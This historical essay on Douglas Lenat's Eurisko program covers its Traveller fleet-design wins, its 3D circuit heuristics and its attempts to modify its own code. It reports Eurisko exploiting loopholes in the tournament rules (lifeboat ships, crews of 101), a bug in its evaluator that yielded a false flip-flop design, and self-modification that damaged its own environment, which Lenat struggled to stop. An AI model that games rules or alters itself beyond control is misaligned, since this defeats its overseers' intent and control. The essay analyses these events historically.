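Nearly all of Eurisko's successful new heuristics, in microchips and elsewhere, had changes to their IF parts, and very few had changes to their THEN parts. Lenat and colleagues did not know whether this was a fact about heuristics or a defect in the program.

Lenat's 1980 analysis suggests why conditions are safer to change than actions. Narrowing a condition makes a rule apply less often. At best, this removes only the cases where the rule does harm, as when "draw a diagram" is restricted to conjectures in geometry, but it can also remove useful cases. A more specific action can be more powerful, but it may do harm where the old one helped. For example, "generalize a predicate by deleting one of the conditions joined by AND" gives more precise guidance than "generalize a predicate", but it is meaningless for a predicate that has no such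 conditions.

The notation probably contributed too. Eurisko had divided the conditions into small pieces, while much of what H65 did was still in two large slots, ThenCompute and ThenAnalyze. Large pieces are hard to change successfully, and because few changes to the actions succeeded, little prompted the program to divide them further.

Eurisko could gain only so much by narrowing a rule's condition, since the narrower rule could not suggest any step that the original did not. Lenat had seen a related problem when he, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe arranged AM's 243 heuristics from general to specific in 12 levels. Most of the specific rules were no more powerful than the general ones above them, and fewer than 50 rules in four levels could do the same work. Lenat called this the shallow-tree problem. It meant that specializing a heuristic would usually produce nothing better than the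 original.

He pointed out that a specialized rule can still be better in one respect, such as speed. The heuristic that added a time check to itself is an example. This kind of improvement makes old advice less work to follow, but new advice had to come from elsewhere, such as comparing successful designs with failed ones.

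## The winning fleets of 1981 and 1982

Eurisko learned to design wargame fleets by comparing the winners and losers of simulated battles. The work began in June 1981 and led to the program's best-known success. On the Fourth of July weekend, Lenat entered a tournament in San Mateo, California, with a fleet that he and Eurisko had designed. He won, although he had never played the game before. He won again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules.

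### The game

The game, Trillion Credit Squadron, is part of Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game from an Illinois company, Game Designers' Workshop. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships, and the fleets then fight in pairs. Designing a ship involves trade-offs. For example, extra armour protects it but makes it less agile, and a more powerful engine may need more fuel. A fleet could have up to 100 ships, and there were far too many possible designs to check systematically.

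The rules quoted in collins355's forum thread *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* also limited the fleet as a whole to 200 pilots. Under those rules, the fleet had to be able to jump a set distance between stars, and some of its ships had to be able to collect fuel from a gas giant.

In battle, each side puts some ships in a front line, where they can fire and be hit, and keeps the rest in reserve. Both sides fire at the same time. The players choose the range, the front-line ships and the targets, and make few other decisions. Lenat considered most battles tactically trivial because the fleet designs decided them. This suited Eurisko, which could design fleets and simulate battles but had no special skill in tactics.

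### The setup

Lenat typed 146 units into Eurisko by hand, describing the weapons, types of damage, chances of hitting and rules for building a fleet. He entered the energy gun on 4 June, a month before the tournament. The units included three new heuristics for running simulations. One checked whether a battle was over, another predicted the winner when one side's advantage kept growing, and the third predicted a draw when both sides' strengths had stopped changing.

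Eurisko's unit for playing a fleet battle had no examples, so one of the program's general heuristics then started the work by proposing to find some. Each example required the program to design fleets and make them fight.

Lenat also supplied the first fleet, which had 20 large ships. Each was fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one huge "spinal" gun. This was close to the ideal fleet of about 20 giant ships that the game's designers had calculated using linear programming, a standard mathematical method for finding the best mix under a set of constraints. Most of the other entrants brought similar fleets.

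Every evening in June, Lenat started Eurisko on one or more Xerox 1100 workstations, and in the morning he reviewed its findings. He deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the ratings of those he liked, intervening after about every 12 hours of machine time. By the time he wrote his account in 1982, the program had spent 1,300 hours on the game. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, an article based partly on an interview with Lenat, reported about 10,000 simulated battles. If the two figures cover the same runs, a battle took about eight minutes on average, which fits Lenat's range of 2 to 30 minutes. But reaching 1,300 hours in June alone would have required three or four machines running all night, every night, so the total may include later work for the 1982 tournament.

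### How battles became design rules

At first, Eurisko randomly changed the number, size or weapons of its ships. It used the game's formulas to discard illegal designs before simulating them. After each battle, it looked for differences between the two fleets, usually between individual ships, and turned them into possible rules.

If the winning fleet had both more ships and thicker armour than the loser, "prefer more ships" and "prefer thicker armour" would each explain the result. Eurisko first checked such candidate rules against the battles it had already recorded. If more than one rule fit, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then simulated more battles to see which fleet won.

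Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth. It treated the situation as a local maximum and tried a very different fleet next.

The first patterns showed that fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Armour gradually replaced agility, and large numbers of small missiles replaced the huge guns. Each new rule limited the changes that Eurisko would try, so it wasted fewer battles on poor designs. This is a gain at level 2, as defined earlier, although most of the rules applied only to this game, and some only to its 1981 version.

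A rule could also be right for the wrong reason. Energy guns failed because of armour, but Eurisko linked their failure to their inability to fire at long range. It concluded that a weapon useless at one range is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was good advice.

The most general rule Eurisko found was the "nearly extreme" heuristic. When the program changed a parameter of a ship or fleet, it should choose a value just short of the highest or lowest possible. The main ships of the 1981 fleet had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and carried one weapon of each small type instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships out of a possible 100.

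By a rough calculation, a rule that leaves two of the ten values for each of a ship's 50 parameters, one near each end of the range, cuts the number of possible ships from 10⁵⁰ to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. That is still far too many to simulate, but the program can often find the better end of the range by trying both. Some of the specialist ships in the same fleet were exceptions to the rule, with the slowest possible engines or the largest possible computer.

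### The 96 ships

The *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, a magazine for the game's players, published the 1981 fleet in its tenth issue. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet*, a 1995 exchange between Munn, Clark and colleagues on a players' mailing list, reproduces what appears to be the same fleet. According to the exchange, the magazine recorded Lenat's win but did not mention a computer. The roles in this table come partly from Lenat and partly from players who have studied the designs.

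| Class | Number | Tons each | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | Slow, heavily armoured missile ship for the front line |
| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | Probably a tanker, to meet the refuelling rule |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | Carries a meson gun, which can destroy even heavily armoured ships |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | Destroys small ships that other weapons cannot hit |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | "Lifeboat" that is almost impossible to hit |
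| Bee | 3 | 99 | Small fighter with no clear purpose |

The Eurisko-class ships had cheap hulls made from hollowed-out asteroids and many more types of weapon than they needed. Lenat explained that the single laser on most of them was there only to absorb damage. A member of the mailing list pointed out that when a ship lost a weapon, the defender could choose which one. A hit on the last battery of its type only weakened it, so a useless laser could take several hits that would otherwise have destroyed missiles.

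Eurisko also exploited the rule for hits on the crew. A hit reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100, and 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. No crew size in the published list is 101, but the 75 main ships had 131 people each, which a first hit would also have reduced to 100.

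The program found the lifeboat by accident. In one simulated battle, a fleet was losing badly, but its last ship was so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it. Under the 1981 rules, ships in reserve could repair themselves, so a losing player could put the lifeboat alone in the front line, repair the other ships behind it, and start the battle again.

Eurisko then looked for a ship that could destroy a lifeboat, and settled on a slow one with the largest possible computer and one enormous particle accelerator. Players usually ignored this weapon because it had little effect on heavy armour, but it was very easy to aim. Lenat described one lifeboat and a couple of these hunters, but the published list has seven lifeboats and three hunters.

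### Winning the 1981 tournament

Lenat described a typical battle in which his 96 ships faced 20 large ones. In the first exchange of fire, the enemy sank 15 of his ships and lost 5, leaving 81 against 15. After the second exchange, it was 70 against 11. Two more exchanges left 46 against 1, and a fifth finished the battle.

Lenat lost about three times as many ships as his opponent in each exchange, but his fleet was large enough to absorb the losses. In the early exchanges, he lost about 15 percent of his fleet each time, while the enemy lost at least 25 percent of its ships and the same share of its firepower, so the enemy's return fire weakened with each volley.

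The full sequence could have happened only about once in the tournament, because Lenat's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the later ones gave up in the first or second exchange. Johnson gives the same final score, 46 against 1, for the first match.

Unlike earlier opponents, the other player in the final also had heavily armoured ships with low agility and few large weapons. Lenat explained to him that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, it could retreat behind its lifeboat, make repairs and come back as often as necessary. The opponent had no lifeboat and nothing that could hit one, so he surrendered.

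Without the lifeboats, the final might have lasted a very long time. Players in the forum thread *Eurisko and TCS* calculated that after about 65 rounds, two fleets of Eurisko-class ships would each be repairing as much damage as they took. After that, only the meson guns could decide the battle.

Lenat's two accounts differ on the length of the tournament. His 1983 paper gives the tournament six rounds, while Lenat and colleagues wrote in 1982 that the fleet won seven battles in a row. Metz, in *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense*, wrote that several hundred gamers gathered for the event, but they cannot all have competed, because a knockout has room for at most 64 players in six rounds or 128 in seven.

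Lenat wrote that the victory made him the top-ranked player in the United States. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a blog post by a fan of the game, lists three national tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner, and no play-off between them, so the title "national champion" somewhat overstates his win. The blogger thought Lenat's fleet would have beaten the other two winners' conventional fleets.

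Some players doubt that the fleet should have qualified. All its ships needed external fuel tanks to make an interstellar jump and dropped them before the battle, so they could not leave again. But the rules required only that the fleet could make the jump, and the organizers accepted it.

### New rules in 1982

The organizers tried to close the loopholes. In the draft *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982), Housman, who ran some of the tournaments, proposed the following changes, among others.

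| Problem in 1981 | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Repairs during a battle were unrealistically quick | No repairs in tournaments |
| Some ships were impossible to hit | A roll of 12 always hits a fighter |
| Players bought single batteries of weapons to absorb damage | A hit destroys a battery in a turret, except on very small ships |
| Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out | Missiles have weight, and ships carry a limited supply |
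| Some battles reached 550 rounds without a result | The side that loses the smaller share of its fleet's cost wins |

Housman wrote that the "rocks" (armoured asteroids) had won tournaments in 1981 and that nuclear missiles were the best weapon. He also wrote that designers in general bought single batteries. His account and the similar fleet in the final suggest that human players had found some of the same weaknesses in the rules without Eurisko. His account is also hard to reconcile with the blogger's view that the other two winners used conventional fleets.

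Lenat first tested the program under new rules at a regional tournament in the San Francisco Bay Area in February 1982, which he also won. Lenat and colleagues wrote that the organizers announced a dozen changes a couple of days beforehand. Victory now depended on the monetary value of the damage, and a battle ended after 40 exchanges of fire. Eurisko designed a large ship with huge weapons and no defences, and Lenat built 40 of them, one for each exchange. The enemy sank each ship in turn, but because most players spent most of their money on defences, each of his ships could do more damage in credits than it cost.

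Lenat may have had more warning than this account suggests. He had a copy of Housman's draft in his computer files at Stanford by 4 February, more than a week before the tournament, and it proposed deciding battles by cost. One comment on the draft mentions a limit on the number of turns.

The second Origins tournament took place in Baltimore in July. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers had announced the final rules only a week or so earlier. Most of the ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, the opposite of the year before. They still carried no large weapons, although the new rules had made them much cheaper. One type of ship with practically no defences decided the final, where the opponent again resigned without firing.

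Little else is certain about this fleet. Neither the blogger nor Pete, in *Eurisko and TCS*, could find a list of its ships. In a popular story about 1982, the fleet destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the rest. Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention this, but Housman's draft makes it plausible. The draft would have let players abandon damaged ships, and a comment on it proposed calculating a fleet's agility without them.

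Lenat attributed the second win to the heuristics that Eurisko had kept. Many of the designs and specific rules from 1981 were now illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked. For example, the "nearly extreme" rule, which favours values near either end of the range, quickly led to the ship with almost no defences. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough to find a winning fleet in the first year.

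This is close to the test of a better designer described earlier, where one discards the designs, keeps the rules and starts again. The program took a month in 1981 and two days for the regional tournament. But Lenat reported no comparison run without the learned heuristics, and other things had improved too. This time he had a working simulator from the start, and a year's experience of the game and of what Eurisko tended to find.

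### Did the organizers ban Eurisko?

When Lenat revised his paper in October 1982, he still expected to compete in 1983. He wrote that the organizers would prohibit drop tanks, which would force a complete redesign, and that he looked forward to it. By 1984, his account had changed. He told Johnson that the organizers had "basically asked us not to compete again" and had said that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won. He did not want that, so he stayed away.

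Many others have repeated the story, including Eric Drexler in his book *Engines of Creation*. The versions that players have collected include no statement from the organizers, so the story rests on Lenat's word. Even in his version, the organizers asked him to stay away but did not formally ban him.

### Who deserves the credit

Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that Eurisko had come up with all the innovative designs and design rules and had recognized the importance of most of them. His own part was to recognize the importance of the rest and to remove mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of computing time. He thought neither he nor the program could have won alone.

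The lifeboat shows how hard it is to separate Eurisko's contribution from Lenat's. The 1983 paper credits the program with discovering it and with the resulting strategy, "include one such ship." According to the 1982 article, Lenat noticed the surviving lifeboat one morning while looking through the night's battles. Eurisko had underrated its importance, so he and his colleagues made sure to include one. If the 1982 account is right, the program produced the ship, but Lenat saw that it could win the final.

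A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong discussion, gave the program much less credit. The commenter thought that Lenat had probably won the tournament himself and had used Eurisko to run simulations that would have been tedious by hand. A fast simulator would certainly have been a great advantage over players who had to roll dice for every battle. But this explanation leaves out the rules that Eurisko derived from the battles, which Lenat's papers describe in some detail. How much those rules added to the simulator is unknown, because Lenat reported no run of the simulator without them, and none in which he left the program alone for the whole month.

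Lenat wrote that Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes and lucky interactions between rules, with little application to real naval design. Other players relied on ideas from real warfare, which led them to the sort of fleet that the game's designers expected. Eurisko had no such ideas, so it could explore designs that seemed absurd. The loopholes were useful because the tournament followed the same rules as the simulator. If Lenat had used the program to design real warships, a crew of 101 that could take its first casualties without effect would have been only an error in the simulation.

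## Eurisko's three-dimensional circuit structures

In July 1981, a few weeks after the first tournament, Lenat gave Eurisko the task of inventing devices for microchips with several layers of working silicon, whose designs people could build and test outside the simulator. He worked on the problem part-time for about six months with James Gibbons, a Stanford engineer who had made the first chips of this kind, and William Sutherland, a consultant who knew both chip design and artificial intelligence. Lenat reused some of the wargame material, making the unit for the set of all devices by copying and editing the unit for the set of all ships.

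### A field without experts

An ordinary chip of the time had its transistors in one layer, at the surface of a silicon crystal. To add another layer, Gibbons covered the chip with a thin film of silicon and melted it with a laser, so that it recrystallized into material good enough for transistors. He then put metal on top. Repeating the process gives alternating layers of silicon and metal. Nobody had yet built more than a few layers, and Lenat and colleagues thought this was mainly because there were few designs worth building.

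Researchers usually obtained a program's heuristics by interviewing a specialist, but three-dimensional circuit design had none. The few people working on stacked chips borrowed rules from flat chips, and many of those rules came from older technologies in which wires were small and cheap. The team could easily test whether a new device was smaller or faster than an old one, but such tests gave little help in inventing one. They therefore wanted Eurisko to find design rules as well as designs.

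### Known devices from a tailored language

Doped silicon, which contains impurities that make it conduct, comes in two kinds. In n-doped silicon the current consists of electrons. In p-doped silicon it consists of holes, which are missing electrons that behave like positive charges. Eurisko's first circuit language described devices at the level of these charge carriers. It had nouns for doped and undoped regions and verbs for putting regions side by side and applying electric fields. One device, Device-817, looked like this:

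```
(ApplyEField
  (ApplyOrthogonalEField
    (Abut NRegion PRegion NRegion)))
```

Eurisko quickly found the MOSFET, which is the standard transistor in microchips, as well as the junction diode (a p-doped region next to an n-doped one) and the bipolar transistor. In essence, a MOSFET has a p-doped region between two n-doped ones. One electric field drives charge from end to end, and a second field at right angles to it switches the path on.

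Lenat and colleagues were not surprised, because they had worked out by hand which nouns and verbs would produce the well-known devices, so those devices were short expressions in the language. To find anything new at this level, Eurisko would have needed many more equations, along with rules for when to use each one and which terms to ignore.

They looked for a simpler description instead. One that recorded only which regions were connected allowed too many devices that nobody could lay out in real space, so they settled on a model between the two.

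### Circuits as stacks of tiles

In the tile model, a device is a three-dimensional array of equal cubes. Each cube consists of one of five materials: n-doped silicon, p-doped silicon, nearly undoped silicon (called channel), metal or insulator. Layers of silicon alternate with layers of metal and insulator. A thin oxide coating separates each channel tile from the metal above and below it, so the metal can influence the channel without touching it. The simulator treated voltages as high or low and used two switching rules:

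- Two n tiles on opposite sides of a channel tile become connected if a metal tile directly above or below the channel is high.
- Two p tiles in the same position become connected if the metal is low.

The same channel tile can therefore carry either electrons or holes, depending on its neighbours. The model leaves out sizes, shapes and most of the physics, so thousands of devices in the earlier language correspond to a single arrangement of tiles. The team relied on Gibbons to find a way to make any arrangement that looked interesting.

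For each new device, Eurisko worked out which tiles were permanently connected, found the switches, and simulated every combination of inputs. It then compared the result with known functions, which ranged from logical AND to display decoders and included mathematical operations left over from its earlier work. A device could also have matched a wargame operation, but none did. Finally, Eurisko rated the device using heuristics that favoured doing a known job in less space, or two jobs in much less space than two separate devices.

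### The flip-flop that needed a twist

At first, Eurisko combined tiles and small devices without heuristics to suggest which combinations were promising. It produced a new device of 3 × 3 × 3 tiles every 0.9 seconds. A device with two silicon layers, with three choices per tile, around a metal layer with two choices per tile has 3¹⁸ × 2⁹ possible arrangements, or about 200 billion. At that rate, one machine would have needed about 5,700 years to generate them all. The team ran the program on several machines for about a month, using thousands of machine-hours, and got few useful designs.

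During a week-long run, Eurisko reported a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit by remaining in either of two states. The team had trouble visualizing such devices, so they had bought ceramic shower tiles in various colours to build models. They used the tiles to work out why Eurisko had wrongly classified the device as a flip-flop.

Eurisko had introduced a bug while trying to improve its own code, so it no longer always checked where an array ended. When it looked for the right-hand neighbour of the last column, it used the first column, turned upside down. This joined the ends of the design with a half twist, forming a Möbius strip. A device built that way would work as a flip-flop and need far fewer regions than a standard memory cell, but Lenat and colleagues did not consider it cost-effective to manufacture.

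The bug changed the evaluator, so the search found a good design for the wrong geometry. Eurisko could not detect the mistake by simulating the device again, because it would have used the same faulty code. Later accounts left out the bug. In 1983, Lenat listed the compact flip-flop among the results without mentioning the twist. Johnson described the Möbius strip but not how it arose.

### The symmetry heuristic

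The team then kept the tile model and gave Eurisko about a hundred heuristics. These included general rules from its work in other fields, such as looking for trends and trying extreme cases. The most productive rule was to take a highly rated structure and add whatever would make it more symmetric. Eurisko applied this rule to a basic switch, which consists of a channel tile between two n tiles, with a metal tile above the channel. Six of the first twelve devices were valuable, and they appear to be these:

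| Device, in order of appearance | What it does |
|---|---|
| The switch with a second metal tile below the channel | Connects the n tiles if either metal tile is high (OR) |
| The same device with p tiles | Connects the p tiles unless both metal tiles are high (NAND) |
| One metal tile between two n-type switches | Operates both switches at once |
| One metal tile between a p-type switch and an n-type switch | Works as an inverter, which turns high into low and low into high |
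| The basic switch with p tiles on the two free sides of the channel | Connects the n tiles when the metal is high and the p tiles when it is low |
| The previous device with a second metal tile below the channel (the twelfth device) | Computes NAND and OR at once |

At about 30 seconds per device, the first dozen took about six minutes. Gibbons and Lee (1980) had already described a working version of the inverter in *One-gate-wide CMOS Inverter on laser-recrystallized polysilicon*, with the n-type transistor on top instead of the p-type one. Eurisko's rediscovery is evidence that the heuristic led to good designs, but it also means that at most five of the six valuable devices, all closely related versions of the same switch, were new.

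Lenat and colleagues called the twelfth device the JMOS cross. Its channel tile sits in the middle, with n tiles on two opposite sides, p tiles on the other two, and metal tiles above and below. To use it for logic, the designer holds one n tile and one p tile high and reads the outputs from the tiles opposite them:

| Upper metal | Lower metal | Output at the n tile (OR) | Output at the p tile (NAND) |
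|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | High |
| Low | High | High | High |
| High | Low | High | High |
| High | High | High | Low |

When one metal tile is high and the other low, both paths conduct, and a current of electrons crosses a current of holes at right angles within a single thin layer of silicon. The team had found it very hard to imagine that such a device was possible until they saw the design. Gibbons made JMOS crosses in his laboratory in April 1982, so the evidence for the device came from fabrication as well as simulation.

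The device is also compact. It has seven tiles, but neighbouring crosses can share their n and p tiles, and stacked ones can share their metal tiles, so each cross in a large array adds only one tile of each of the four types. A working circuit would probably need more. The simulator apparently treated any output not connected to a high voltage as low, but a real output with no connection keeps its old voltage for a while, so the circuit would need an extra part beyond the seven tiles to pull the voltage down.

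### How much the heuristics helped

Running the heuristics slowed the program from 0.9 seconds per device to about 30, but Lenat and colleagues reported that the share of valuable devices rose from one in 10,000 to one in 10. The program therefore found valuable devices about thirty times as fast with the heuristics, taking about five minutes for each one instead of two and a half hours.

The published hit rates don't agree, however, and the gain depends on which of them one uses.

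| Search | Reported hit rate | Computing time per useful device |
|---|---|---|
| Without heuristics | Below 1 in a billion | More than 28 years |
| Without heuristics | 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 hours |
| With heuristics, first twelve devices | 6 in 12 | 1 minute |
| With heuristics | 1 in 10 | 5 minutes |
| "Plausible candidates" in Lenat's 1983 paper | 1 in 500 | About 4 hours, at 30 seconds each |

The first two rates both come from the 1982 article, and neither fits the rest of it. Lenat later wrote that the circuit work used about ten times as much computing as the fleet designs, which had taken more than a thousand hours. At the unguided speed, Eurisko could have produced about 40 million devices in 10,000 hours, so the team must have estimated the rate of one in a billion rather than measured it. At a rate of one in 10,000, thousands of hours would have produced many hundreds of valuable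 devices, but the team reported few. Perhaps the higher rate included devices that were already known.

Even so, the extreme figure spread. In *Prospects for Expert Systems in CAD*, a 1983 trade magazine article, Mark Stefik and Johan de Kleer of Xerox compared one in a billion with one in 10, figures they took from the team's account. By those figures, the heuristics made the search about three million times as efficient.

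The hit rates with heuristics may come from different stages of the work. Half of the first dozen devices were valuable, so the rate could have fallen to one in 10 and then to one in 500 as Eurisko used up the simple variations on a switch. AM's hit rate had fallen in a similar way. But Lenat published no log of the later runs, and he may have used a different standard when he called devices "interesting". The 1982 article also concludes that the team did not yet understand which heuristics would give a reasonable hit rate. That would be odd if one device in 10 was valuable. If one in 500 is right and each candidate took 30 seconds, the guided search took longer per useful device than an unguided one with a hit rate of one in 10,000.

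Part of the gain came from the starting point, since the symmetry heuristic began with a working switch, while the unguided search had combined tiles at random. The team reported no run that made random changes to a working switch, so the contribution of symmetry itself is unknown.

It is also unclear whether Eurisko had improved its own search. The article says the program had accumulated the general heuristics in other fields, but its conclusion lists the symmetry heuristic among a few that "had to be added". Neither passage credits Eurisko with discovering the symmetry heuristic. If Lenat supplied it, the faster search is evidence that heuristics help, but not that Eurisko improved itself.

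The work did produce some new design rules. One was to run wires north–south in every second metal layer and east–west in the others. Another was that when a designer folds a flat circuit into layers, a single piece of metal should replace most pairs of gates that share a control signal. Both are sensible, but Gibbons and Lee's inverter had already used the second.

The team also found several devices by hand while working out how to describe circuits to the program, including one in which the doping extends only halfway down a region. To help people follow Eurisko's designs, they added a stereoscopic display, viewed with a mirror held upright at the bridge of the nose. Eurisko could describe what a design did in more general terms, but by the time it finished, it was usually ready to start on the next one.

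### Did any of the devices reach production?

No account from the following two years mentions a commercial chip that used one of Eurisko's designs. In 1984, Johnson called the wargame the program's "most profitable success" so far, and the only circuit he described was the Möbius-strip memory cell.

Gibbons went on to study stacked devices in general. Gibbons, Giles and colleagues (1983), in *Circuit Simulation of Three-Dimensional Device in Beam-Recrystallized Polysilicon Films*, compared them using the score

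yᴹ / (A × t)

where M is the number of masking steps needed to make the device, y is the share of chips that survive each step, A is the area and t is the delay. Extra layers save area but usually need more steps. If 95 percent of chips survive each step, for example, going from 8 steps to 12 reduces the share of good chips from 66 to 54 percent. The stacked design then has to reduce area times delay by about 19 percent just to break even.

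Gibbons and colleagues concluded that memory was more likely than logic to be an early product, except in special cases. This conclusion was unfavorable to the JMOS cross, which is a logic device. They also described transistors on both surfaces of a single silicon film, each with its own gate, an arrangement that resembles the cross. But they explained it as the result of folding and rotating a flat transistor and did not mention Eurisko.

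The idea of stacking an inverter's two transistors outlasted Eurisko. About forty years after Gibbons and Lee's device, Intel engineers built a stacked inverter from much smaller transistors. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel’s Stacked Nanosheet Transistors Could Be the Next Step in Moore’s Law* reported that stacking halved the area of a simple circuit and presented it as a technology for future chips.

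## Eurisko working on itself, and how the project ended

Lenat treated Eurisko's own heuristics, notation and Lisp code as subjects the program could research, like ships and circuits. This let Eurisko try to improve itself, which it did while working on mathematics, programming and heuristics in general. Some of its changes were improvements, but most were useless or harmful.

### Mathematics a second time

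Lenat first had Eurisko work on the set theory that AM had started from. About 50 general heuristics replaced most of AM's 243. The program spent half its time reproducing AM's results, a quarter on concepts Lenat called awful, and a quarter looking for new heuristics and new kinds of slot.

Lenat reported that Eurisko started with about 200 mathematical concepts and considered another thousand in some 500 hours. It found 200 of the new concepts interesting, and people who inspected them agreed. These 200 included the 11 heuristics and 7 kinds of slot mentioned earlier, so the program found a valuable heuristic about every 45 hours. That 20 percent is well below the share of acceptable concepts that Lenat reported for AM, yet he wrote that Eurisko did slightly better than AM. He may have used a stricter standard for "interesting" than for "acceptable".

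One of the new heuristics concerned inverse functions. Eurisko could multiply numbers quickly, but it needed a long time to find all the ways of factoring one. Searching for a better method would have taken less time, so the program made a rule that it is usually worth looking for a fast algorithm before using an inverse function even once. Lenat wrote that Eurisko would have run better with this rule from the beginning. The rule is sound, but it is about computing and would apply equally well outside mathematics. Lenat also improved some of the results by hand, for example by replacing an inefficient factoring method that Eurisko had found with an efficient one.

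Three of the new kinds of slot were a small gain at level 3, because they helped the program recognize trivial results. Many of the functions it invented always returned the same value, returned their input unchanged, or did the same thing as the function they came from. Eurisko created a slot for each case, so that a heuristic could state briefly that it applied to that case.

Eurisko found no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suggested that mathematicians had already explored these fields so thoroughly that little was left to find by simple induction and analogy. He also thought the cause might be the rigid, traditional way he had organized the program's mathematical knowledge, in which case a better notation might have helped even in an old field. He reported no experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

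### Lisp and the program's own code

For the work on programming, Lenat gave Eurisko units for 200 of the most common functions in Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp it ran on. He wanted a unit for every function the program used, but only about half of Eurisko's own functions got one.

Two of the units described tests of sameness. EQ checks whether two expressions are the same object in memory, while EQUAL checks whether they have the same contents. If a program builds the list (a b c) twice, the two lists are EQUAL but not EQ. Lenat had not told Eurisko how the tests were related, but it collected examples of both and correctly conjectured that EQ was stricter.

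A heuristic then suggested putting an EQ test at the front of EQUAL, so that the slower comparison of contents would run only if the objects were different. To Lenat's surprise, this made EQUAL faster. Eurisko had come across a small bug in the Xerox version of Interlisp that made EQUAL much slower than EQ when both inputs were the same object. The bug was fixed immediately, so this gain came only once.

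Eurisko also used the conjecture on its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Lenat had chosen between the two fairly carefully when he wrote the program, so most switches from EQ to EQUAL were useless. Most switches from EQUAL to EQ introduced bugs, because the program no longer recognized separate copies of the same list as equal. Lenat reported occasional improvements but did not say how many.

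Eurisko made a similar discovery about joining lists. APPEND copies the first list before attaching the second, while NCONC saves time by overwriting the end of the first list. This also lengthens the list for any other part of the program that uses it. Eurisko put EQ and NCONC into a new category of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat considered a useful idea for Interlisp programmers.

The program then defined the objects for which EQ and EQUAL always agree, which are essentially atoms, Lisp's indivisible symbols. Once it had this concept, it began applying list operations to atoms, including one that overwrites everything after a list's first element. An atom has no such part, and the operation can destroy data that the Lisp system needs. Eurisko damaged its own working environment this way, and Lenat had trouble stopping it.

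Another heuristic came from errors in loosening tests by removing conditions. Removing the first condition from "x is not zero and 10/x is greater than 2" will sometimes make the program try to divide by zero. But removing either condition from "x is even and x is greater than 10" leaves a valid, looser test. Eurisko learned that AND sometimes means "do these in sequence", and that removing conditions is likely to work only when the order does not matter.

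Lenat concluded that a large program has thousands of parts that depend on one another, so a random change usually breaks it. As with the heuristics, Eurisko succeeded only with functions that he had divided into small slots. Small slots did not help with the control loop, and he blamed Eurisko's failures there on its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

### What a change to a rule looked like

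Lenat's papers mostly describe the changes he learned from. Two logs from March 1981, about three months before the first tournament, also record routine changes. The log of 29 March, preserved in the SAILDART archive (1981), includes work on H1, a rule to specialize an action if it is sometimes useful but more than four-fifths of its results are poor. H1 is evidently the heuristic that produced the 298 variants.

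Eurisko applied H1 to itself. It picked some of the rule's slots, either at random or because they had a high Worth, and made a new rule from each by changing one item in the slot. It treated other units the same way. These are the changes it made to heuristics in the first 251 tasks:

| Rule | What Eurisko changed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The rule proposes a search for "SubSlots" instead of "Specializations" | It later proposed looking for sub-slots of a heuristic and found none |
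| H1 | One of its two relevance tests counts only indirect applications (two variants) | Neither variant seems to have fired |
| H1 | The rule uses a variant's name instead of its own when it rates a conjecture | Practically the same rule |
| H1 | The threshold for printing its message is 5 instead of 13 | The same rule, with different printing |
| H4, which plans tests of new concepts | The words of its short description are shuffled and repeated | Eurisko destroyed it as a duplicate |
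| H19, which deletes duplicates | The threshold for printing its message is 1 or 982 instead of 14 (two variants) | The same rule, with different printing |
| H19 | The test for duplicates uses only slots that do not define a unit | It could probably delete units that were really new |
| H19 | The words of its short description are shuffled and repeated | Eurisko destroyed it as a duplicate |
| H19 | Its Worth is 814 instead of 150 | Eurisko destroyed it as a duplicate |

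In this early run, Eurisko made 16 new units, including changed versions of other units such as the one for AND, and destroyed 6 as duplicates. Three of the remaining 10 differed from the originals only in when they printed a message. Later runs may have gone better, but this result fits Lenat's count of 2 potentially useful rules among 298.

The program had not always recognized such copies. In a log from nine days earlier (Lenat, 1981), Eurisko kept units that differed from the originals only in their Worth. H19 does not appear in that log. Eurisko named its variants by adding a hyphen and a number, as in H1-1, so Lenat probably wrote H19 himself.

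Near-copies of rules could also distort Eurisko's choice of work. When the program reached H19 on 29 March, the original H1 and three of its variants seem to have fired. Three of these four rules proposed the same task, a search for specializations of H19, and the agenda counted the proposals as three reasons for it. Elsewhere in the log, a second reason adds 100 to a task's priority, so the two extra proposals seem to have raised this task's priority from 432 to 632 without adding any information.

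Random changes to Worth had a similar effect. The task of studying the copy of H19 with a shuffled description had a priority of 426, while the task of studying the copy with a Worth of 814 had a priority of 758. Eurisko had already destroyed both copies.

### Learning from a bad rule

Sometimes a failed change did lead to a better rule. The clearest case is H12, a heuristic that Eurisko generalized by replacing AND with OR. Judging from SAILDART's log, the program apparently tried this because its unit for AND listed OR as a generalization. The substitution was formally correct but did not improve H12.

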